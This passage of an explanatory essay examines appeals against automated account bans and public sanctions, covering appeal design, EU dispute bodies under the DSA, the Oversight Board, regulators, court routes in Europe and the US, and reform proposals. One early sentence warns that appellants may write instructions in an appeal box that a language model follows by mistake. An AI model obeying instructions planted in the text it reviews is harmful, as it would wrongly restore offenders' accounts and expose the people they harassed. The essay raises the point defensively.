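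In the third row, the model also rejects 60% of the violators' appeals and 5% of the innocent people's. This saves another 49 reviewers, so a platform has a strong financial reason to try it. But two systems have now misjudged the 1,000 innocent people it refuses each month, and they most need a person to review their case. In the EU, these refusals would breach the DSA's ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means.

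Read literally, the same ban also applies when software grants a complaint. A cautious platform could have an employee approve restorations in batches and check a sample closely. Few users would object to getting their own account back too easily, but people harassed by a returning offender might.

Appeal forms also give dishonest users a new way to influence the result. They can submit a forged invoice, which may deceive a person as well as a model, or write instructions in the text box that a language model follows by mistake. An explanation alone should therefore never be enough to restore an account automatically. Automatic restoration could require evidence the user can't simply type, such as a record of a login from another country just before the violation.

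### While the appeal is pending

The organisation has to decide whether filing an appeal changes the penalty before the case is reviewed. If every appeal suspended the ban, spammers would appeal automatically to gain a few more days. If all 1 million banned accounts appealed, the platform would need more than 2,500 reviewers. But if filing never changes the penalty, an innocent person stays banned until a reviewer decides the case, however long the queue is.

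A reasonable compromise is to pause any action that the organisation can't undo until the appeal is decided. The marketplace may keep holding Marta's €2,300, but it should not pay it to anyone else. An agency should not collect a debt while the person disputes it, as the Robodebt inquiry recommended. If an account has a long ordinary history, the platform can also replace the ban with read-only access during the appeal, unless the account may put somebody in danger.

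The deadline for appealing should depend on how people learn of the decision and how long the evidence lasts. Michigan gave claimants ten days to answer questionnaires, and many didn't see them in time. The six months allowed under the DSA is long enough for someone who was ill or travelling. But a shop that deletes its video after 30 days can't sensibly offer six months to dispute what the video shows.

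The organisation also needs a deadline for deciding appeals and a consequence for missing it, because otherwise only the people waiting suffer from understaffing. It could promise that if nobody has decided an appeal within 14 days, the penalty drops automatically to the next milder one. Offenders might flood the queue with appeals to trigger this reduction, so the rule should exclude accounts created in bulk and cases of serious danger.

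### What a successful appeal restores

Reopening an account may not end the problem. CTV News reported in August 2025 that a Facebook user named Kosich got his 16-year-old account back, and Meta disabled it again a few days later. This continued for two weeks, until Meta told him there was "nothing more they could do to keep it from happening again", and the account stayed closed.

CTV News does not explain the cause, but a design fault can produce this cycle. If the reviewer restores the account but leaves the detector unchanged, the software will find the same photograph at its next scan, give it the same score and ban the account again. To prevent this, the platform should record which item the reviewer cleared and under which rule, and ignore further flags on that item under that rule. It shouldn't exempt the whole account, because the owner or a hacker could then post anything.

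A complete reversal also removes the strike, reopens linked accounts closed for the same reason, releases withheld money and refunds charges for services the person could not use. If the organisation shared its suspicion with other companies, it has to tell them the suspicion was wrong. The person should get a short explanation of what went wrong, which can help if another company later asks about the closure.

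Reopening the account doesn't repay the income a seller lost while it was closed. A fixed payment for each day of a wrongful closure would spare small sellers from proving their exact losses, and would make delay expensive for the marketplace. Payments could attract fraud, and reviewers under pressure to save money could reject more appeals. Limiting payments to accounts with a record of real earnings would prevent much of the fraud, and the independent sample described above would reveal reviewers who reject too many appeals.

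### Turning reversals into repairs

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that individual appeals do not repair the systems that make the mistakes. Suppose the marketplace closes 1,000 accounts because its software flags old badges on restored radios as suspicious. Fifty sellers appeal, and 40 of them win. The marketplace then reviews a random 100 of the 950 closures that nobody appealed and finds that 60 were wrong. That suggests about 570 more wrongful closures, give or take 90. Appeals have restored roughly one in fifteen of the wrongly closed accounts, and the software will keep making the same mistake.

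Money spent on appeals could therefore do more good elsewhere. If the 128 reviewers restore 20,000 accounts a month for €500,000, each restoration costs €25. For the same sum, a better detector might prevent more wrongful bans, including bans of people who would never have appealed. An organisation therefore cannot answer every criticism of its software by pointing to its appeal system.

But the person who has lost an account is still owed an answer. Ault gains nothing if Meta makes fewer mistakes next year. An improved detector would still make some mistakes, and the people it misjudged would have no way to recover their accounts except by appeal. The argument is a good reason to improve the system while continuing to decide appeals. Engineers can also use reversals to find where the system fails.

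For this to work, the reviewer has to record why the first decision was wrong. Different causes need different repairs.

| Why the reviewer lifted the penalty | What to repair |
|---|---|
| The person supplied new evidence | Ask for that evidence before imposing the penalty |
| The software misread the file | Correct the labels, retrain the detector and test it again |
| The rule doesn't cover what the person did | Rewrite the rule or the instructions to the model |
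| Somebody else was using the account | Check for a hijacking before blaming the owner |
| The violation was real but minor | Add a milder penalty |

Marta's case belongs in the first row if her radio is genuine and 93% of similar photographs really show counterfeits. Adding her photograph to the training data as "genuine" could make the detector count badges as evidence that an item is genuine, which would help counterfeiters and do little for honest sellers. A better fix is to hide the listing and ask for an invoice.

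When several reversals share a cause, the marketplace should search for everyone else affected. In the badge example, it could review all 1,000 closures and restore the wrongly closed accounts without waiting for appeals. At 20 minutes each, the remaining 850 files would take about 283 hours, a little over a month for two reviewers. It should also stop the detector from closing accounts on that ground in the meantime.

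If the detector itself is at fault, engineers can add the corrected cases to its training data. But people who appeal are not typical of everyone the software bans. If nearly all the corrected cases come from confident sellers who write in a common language, the new version may improve for them but not for others. Adding cases from the random review reduces this problem. The engineers should also keep some corrected cases out of the training data to test whether the new version gets them right.

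The same caution applies to rejected appeals. A platform should train its detector on a rejection only if a person examined the evidence. If reviewers reject appeals without reading them, wrongful bans are labelled as confirmed by a human, and the detector learns to repeat its own mistakes.

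## Taking the case outside the organisation

Most people whose appeal fails go no further. According to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and won 30% of the time, leaving about 115 million failed challenges. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that reviews such decisions, had received about 65,000 disputes by September 2026, or roughly one for every 1,800 failed challenges. The periods differ slightly and other bodies also take cases, but the share of failed challenges taken further is still very small.

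Someone who takes a case outside the organisation can try a dispute body, a regulator or a court, and Meta's users can sometimes try the Oversight Board. All of these except court cost little or nothing, but usually only a court will order a company to reopen an account.

### Dispute bodies under Article 21 of the DSA

Article 21 of the DSA lets people in the EU ask an independent body to review a platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up, or suspend or close an account. Small platforms are exempt. A national regulator checks each body's independence and expertise before certifying it for up to five years, and the user chooses among the certified bodies. The service must be free or nearly free for the user. The platform pays the body's fee even when the platform wins, unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. A decision should take no more than 90 days, or 180 in complex cases.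 The decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith.

Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, counts nine bodies in a common network. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in their success. Their funding also invites criticism, because a body that often sides with users will attract more of them, and each brings a fee. According to *Beschwerden wegen Online-Hass schnellen in die Höhe*, a report from May 2026, X is fighting the centre in court and argues that the centre has exceeded its powers. The court had not ruled when the report was published.

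At Appeals Centre Europe, the user fills in a form within six months of the platform's decision. The centre checks that the subject is one it covers and asks the platform for the disputed material. For a closed account, this is the last post that led to the closure. Reviewers then judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default, without seeing the evidence. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

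Asking for the last post works well for an immediate ban. But if a platform closed the account after five strikes, a reviewer who sees only the last post can't tell whether the first four strikes were right. Cancelling any one of the five may be enough to bring the account below the limit.

The centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. It would therefore turn away people falsely accused of posting child sexual abuse material, who have some of the most serious complaints. Hacked users may do better in Austria. The complaints described in *Jahresbericht 2025*, from the dispute body at the media and telecoms regulator RTR, include hacking followed by an account closure.

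The table gives the centre's figures for two periods that overlap by six months. The figures for the later period come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) and The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*.

| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | over 24,000 | 43,000 |
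| Eligible | 12,400 | over 19,600 |
| Decided | about 10,300 | over 16,800 |
| Decided after seeing the material | about 2,900 | nearly 5,000 |
| Platform overruled in those cases | 59% | 74% |
| Decided for the user by default | about 7,400 | about 10,000 |
| Decided for the platform as out of scope | none listed | 1,950 |

In each period, the centre saw the disputed material in fewer than a third of its decisions. Counting defaults as wins raises the success rate for the first period from 59% to 88%. Rhein-Zeitung's *Streit über Social-Media-Posts* (2026) gives a rate of 85% for disputes from Germany, a figure that probably includes defaults.

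The 74% figure is also a poor guide to bans, because many users ask the centre to have someone else's post taken down. These requests made up about 2,100 of the 2,900 cases it reviewed in the first period. In the second period, about 1,000 of the reviewed cases concerned suspected scams that platforms had left up, and the centre found a violation in 86% of them.

### Account bans and compliance

Banned users win less often than people who have lost a single post. In the year to March 2026, the centre overruled platforms in 52% of nearly 600 cases about removed posts, but in 35% of fewer than 150 cases about closed accounts. It had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about accounts, so by the end of that period about 50 people, or one in a hundred, had won a decision based on the evidence.

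Meta sent the relevant material in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 account disputes, and it may have chosen the cases it was surest of, so we cannot conclude that 35% of bans are mistaken. In other cases, platforms said they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile, which is little help. Some also argued that bans for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, but the centre disagrees.

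Cooperation has improved a little. The centre decided nearly 100 account cases on the evidence in September 2026, up from about 10 in May. In one case much like Marta's, Meta had banned an Instagram account for selling counterfeits, but the account appeared to belong to a real Italian shop selling authentic goods. Google, however, sent two pieces of content in response to more than 850 requests over the year. YouTube, which Google owns, had earlier objected that the centre lacked privacy safeguards for user data, according to The Sun Malaysia. YouTube and the centre have since reached a data-sharing agreement, which weakens that objection.

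A decision in the user's favour may still change nothing. By the end of August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe had made over 1,500 decisions and overruled the platform in more than three quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). By then Meta had carried out about 100 of the centre's decisions, around half of those it had responded to, and TikTok had carried out 10 of 20, RTÉ reports. Platforms are therefore confirmed to have carried out about one in ten of the decisions against them, though the true rate may be higher because they often don't report back. In November 2026 the centre still had "poor visibility" of what platforms do with its decisions. It has also begun to let users give the platform a chance to reverse its decision at first contact, so some people may get their accounts back without a ruling from the centre.

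The other bodies are hard to compare with it. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that RTR does not publish its number of final decisions, and that Hungary's body accepts cases only in Hungarian and for a nominal fee. The European Commission counted more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok across all the bodies in the first half of 2025, and platforms lost 52% of the closed cases. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, followed 50 proceedings before four bodies to test the system. User Rights in Berlin has decided cases quickly, while some cases in Malta and Austria have stayed open for months.

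### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews only Meta's decisions. Someone whose post Meta removed, or who reported a post that Meta left up, can appeal to the Board for free after losing Meta's own appeal. The Board selects very few of these cases. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post itself, but can reject its wider recommendations.

The Oversight Board's Charter and Bylaws don't allow it to hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts, although its members have received many complaints from them since 2020. Meta can refer questions that users can't, and the Board decided the June 2026 case about threats to a journalist after such a referral. An earlier referral concerned Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021. The Board accepted the suspension but objected that it had no end date, and the company then set it at two years.

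As long as accounts reach the Board only by referral, Meta chooses which bans the Board examines. The company has little reason to refer a case in which its software mistook a family photograph for abuse. Letting banned users appeal directly could correct this. The Board would still decide only a handful of cases a year, so it could improve the rules for everyone but would not help most people who appealed.

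### Regulators

Anyone in the EU can complain for free to their country's Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises platforms under the DSA. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most of them about inadequate reasons for moderation decisions or reporting systems that were hard to use (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). PPC Land reports 2,033 complaints and 26 formal proceedings. The Bundesnetzagentur passed 237 complaints to Ireland, where Meta, Google, TikTok and X have their European headquarters.

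One proceeding can deal with a fault that hundreds of complainants reported, though twenty-six proceedings may still be fewer than they hoped for. The coordinator checks whether a company follows the law in general, so even a successful complaint may leave the user's own account closed. Meta's binding commitments of November 2026, for example, will give future users a better appeal form, almost three years after the case began, but won't reopen anyone's account. The Brussels Times notes that the European Commission has closed its proceedings on these points.

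A complaint to a data protection authority is free too. The authority must tell the person within three months how the complaint is progressing, and it can order a company to comply with the GDPR, including Article 22. If the company's European headquarters is in another country, the authority there normally leads the case. The Dutch fine against Uber shows how much power these authorities have, but it came about four years after the last deactivations it covered. The fine goes to the state, so drivers have to claim lost income separately.

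In the United States, the FTC collects consumer complaints to find patterns but does not settle individual disputes. Athenia Rodney's complaint to the FTC did not get her accounts back. Workers have better options in a few places, such as Seattle, where the Office of Labor Standards accepts complaints under the city's deactivation ordinance.

People can challenge a ban unofficially by contacting a journalist. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta often lifted a ban when the BBC asked about it, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*. Contacting a journalist is free and can work within days, but reporters choose cases that make good stories.

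### Suing a platform in Europe

A European court can order a platform to reopen an account, sometimes within weeks. In May 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to reopen the page of Der III. Weg, a small far-right party, until after the European election. The lower courts had refused. The Constitutional Court compared the harm of wrongly granting the order with the harm of wrongly refusing it, and concluded that a party locked out before an election could not recover the lost opportunity afterwards. It did not decide whether the party's post had broken Facebook's rules.

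In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms on removing posts and blocking accounts were invalid because they did not commit the company to telling users about a planned block beforehand, giving a reason, and letting them reply before a new decision. The court accepted that a platform may forbid posts that the law allows. Facebook had to restore the posts in dispute.

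Data protection law can support such a claim. X limited the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after its software misjudged a post. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court treated this as a solely automated decision with a significant effect, because he used the account for his work, and ordered X to explain it.

### Suing a platform in the United States

American users face two obstacles. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Congress wrote it mainly to protect platforms from liability for their users' defamatory statements. Courts have reasoned that deciding what to take down is part of publishing, so the law also protects a platform that removes a post or closes an account. The second obstacle is the contract, in which platforms usually reserve broad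 rights to end the service.

Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer, sued Twitter over a permanent ban, claiming that the company had broken its promises to users and changed its rules without proper notice. A California appeals court rejected her claims in 2021 because they challenged decisions Twitter made as a publisher. Twitter's terms also let it suspend accounts at any time "for any or no reason". The federal appeals court for the western states had earlier dismissed Jason Fyk's suit over Facebook pages that he said had more than 25 million followers.

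Stewart found that in all six platform cases among the 168 disputes, the people suing had full evidence about how the systems worked but lost because of Section 230. Stewart acknowledges that six cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a right to evidence would do little for banned users in America unless the law on liability also changed.

The immunity has a good justification. Without it, every spammer could take a platform to court over a closed account, and small sites might stop moderating because they couldn't afford lawyers. But a company that breaks a specific promise is in a different position from one accused only of bad editing. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam advertisements, the federal appeals court for the western states recognised this difference and allowed contract claims to proceed. A platform that promised a human review and didn't provide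 one might therefore be liable, though companies can avoid that risk by promising very little.

Small claims courts have worked better for some people. In 2024 Engadget interviewed five people who had sued Meta in such courts in four states. Three had regained at least one account. Meta may find it cheaper to restore an account than to send someone to a hearing, so these outcomes don't show that the users had valid legal claims. Five cases that came to a reporter's attention also can't establish a success rate.

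### Judicial review and class actions

People can ask a court to review a public agency's decision, and Section 230 does not protect the agency. In judicial review, the court asks whether the agency had legal authority, followed a fair procedure, considered the relevant facts and reached a result that a reasonable agency could reach. If not, the court usually cancels the decision and tells the agency to decide again. The deadlines are short. In England a claimant has to act promptly, and within three months at the latest. In Germany people normally have to object to the agency first, within one month, and the social courts charge benefit claimants no court fee.

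In 2020 four working mothers won a case against the government over the software behind Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit. The system added up the wages each person received within a monthly assessment period. When the women's usual payday fell on a weekend or holiday, their employers paid them early, and the software sometimes counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Their benefit varied widely as a result, and some lost money overall. The government objected that changing an automated system would be expensive. The Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to find a solution was irrational.

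Judicial review can correct a faulty rule for everyone, but it often leaves each person to recover their own money. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, addresses both the rule and the money. It suits software errors because the main question, whether the rule in the program was lawful, is the same for everyone. One expert can examine the rule, the group shares the cost, and people who never complained can benefit.

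Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A class action for about 4,000 people forced the state to disclose it, and in 2016 a federal judge held that the method was so unreliable that it violated due process. Few of those people could have paid on their own for the statistical analysis the case required.

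Class actions work less well when claimants are owed different amounts, which is why the Robodebt settlement combines fixed payments with individual assessments. They are also slow, as claimants in Australia and Michigan found. Many American companies prevent class actions through contracts that require individual arbitration. In the EU, approved organisations can bring representative actions for consumers, including over breaches of the Digital Services Act, but a group of sellers or couriers would usually need a different route.

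### One wrongful ban in two countries

In an invented case, Lena has used her Instagram account for twelve years, mostly for family photographs. It also brings in a few cake orders, worth €15 a day. Meta's software wrongly connects her with a fraud and closes the account, and Meta rejects her appeal. The costs and times in the table are estimates. The German court costs assume that the judge values the dispute at €5,000.

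| Route | Cost to Lena | Time | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: dispute body | Nothing | About 65 days | A default decision that Meta may ignore |
| Germany: complaint to the coordinator | Nothing | Months or longer | The file goes to Ireland, with no order on her account |
| Germany: injunction | About €800 at first, up to €2,400 if she loses | Days to several weeks | A temporary reopening if she has good evidence |
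| Germany: full lawsuit | About €2,700 if she loses | A year or more | A lasting order, perhaps with damages |
| US: complaint to the FTC or state attorney general | Nothing | No fixed time | A record of the complaint, perhaps a letter to Meta |
| US: small claims court | Often $30 to $100 | One to several months | Perhaps a restored account, otherwise little |
| US: federal lawsuit | $405 to file, plus tens of thousands for a lawyer | Months to over a year | Probably dismissal under Section 230 |

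In Germany Lena should not wait 65 days for the dispute body before asking a court for an injunction. Courts grant injunctions only in urgent cases, and many consider a case no longer urgent if the person has waited more than about a month. She could file the dispute at once and apply for the injunction in the same month. If she used the account mainly for business, Meta might argue that she had to sue in Ireland.

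She has little financial reason to go to court. Over 65 days she loses €975 in orders, and an unsuccessful application for an injunction could cost her €2,400. Even with a 60% chance of winning, her expected cost would be 0.4 × €2,400 = €960. That is about as much as the loss she wants to prevent, and she would suffer part of that loss anyway before the court decided. She may still think the photographs justify the risk. Someone who earned €90 a day through the account would have a much stronger financial reason to apply.

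If Lena lived in Ohio, no independent body would review the ban, and her best chance would probably be a small claims suit. She would pay less than in a German court, but she could not count on an order to reopen the account, because small claims courts mainly award money.

### Closing the gaps

The simplest proposal is to make the dispute bodies' decisions binding on platforms. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already works this way. Customers pay nothing to complain about a bank or insurer, the firm pays a fee, and the decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. But the DSA bodies are mostly private organisations that compete for cases, and two of them could reach opposite results on the same post. If their decisions were binding, courts would need the power to review them, and users should not be able to choose the most generous body.

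A narrower rule would address the main failure so far, that platforms send no evidence. If a platform did not supply its evidence within 30 days, it would have to reopen the account until it did. In the year to March 2026, this rule could have applied to most of the 7,400 default decisions. It would let some offenders back in, but only where the platform had failed to send evidence it should have had when it imposed the ban. Accounts involved in threats or child exploitation would need an exception, with a confidential review on a short deadline instead.

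A public ombudsman could also investigate a faulty system without waiting for thousands of separate complaints, but this depends on getting honest information. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, and the government then cited his report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office. An ombudsman for automated sanctions would therefore need the power to demand the software, the legal advice and a sample of files.

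People can already claim compensation under the GDPR and the DSA, but they have to prove their loss, and few will sue over €975. A law could require the fixed daily payment suggested earlier, much as EU law gives airline passengers €250 to €600 for certain delays and cancellations. Suppose a platform had to pay €10 for each day of a wrongful ban. In the earlier staffing example, 20,000 innocent people appealed every month. Making them wait one week would cost the platform €1.4 million, nearly three times the €500,000 it paid its reviewers, so it would save money by hiring more. But a platform that pays for wrongful bans and nothing for missed offenders will raise its threshold for bans, leaving more people exposed to abuse. The law would therefore also have to require platforms to act on serious violations.

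Another proposal would suspend the penalty while an outside body examines the case. Similarly, an objection under German law often stops an agency from enforcing its decision, with exceptions for some benefit cuts. Suspending every platform ban would be hard to defend. If 100 banned users went to the dispute body and 35 were in the right, suspending all the bans for 65 days would spare those 35 a total of 2,275 days without an account but give the other 65 a total of 4,225 extra days on the platform. The balance would get worse as more offenders applied just to gain time. Giving banned users read-only access, preserving their data and pausing paid services would help people like Lena while giving a spammer almost nothing.

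Platforms also object to the cost of more outside reviews. If each review cost €100 and 1% of the 115 million failed challenges went to a dispute body, the platforms would together pay €115 million for 1.15 million cases over two years. The companies could afford this, but the dispute bodies would struggle to handle about 575,000 cases a year, more than 13 times what Appeals Centre Europe received in its latest year. The dispute bodies could start with cases about closed accounts and withheld income, and refuse repeated applications from people who have already abused the system.
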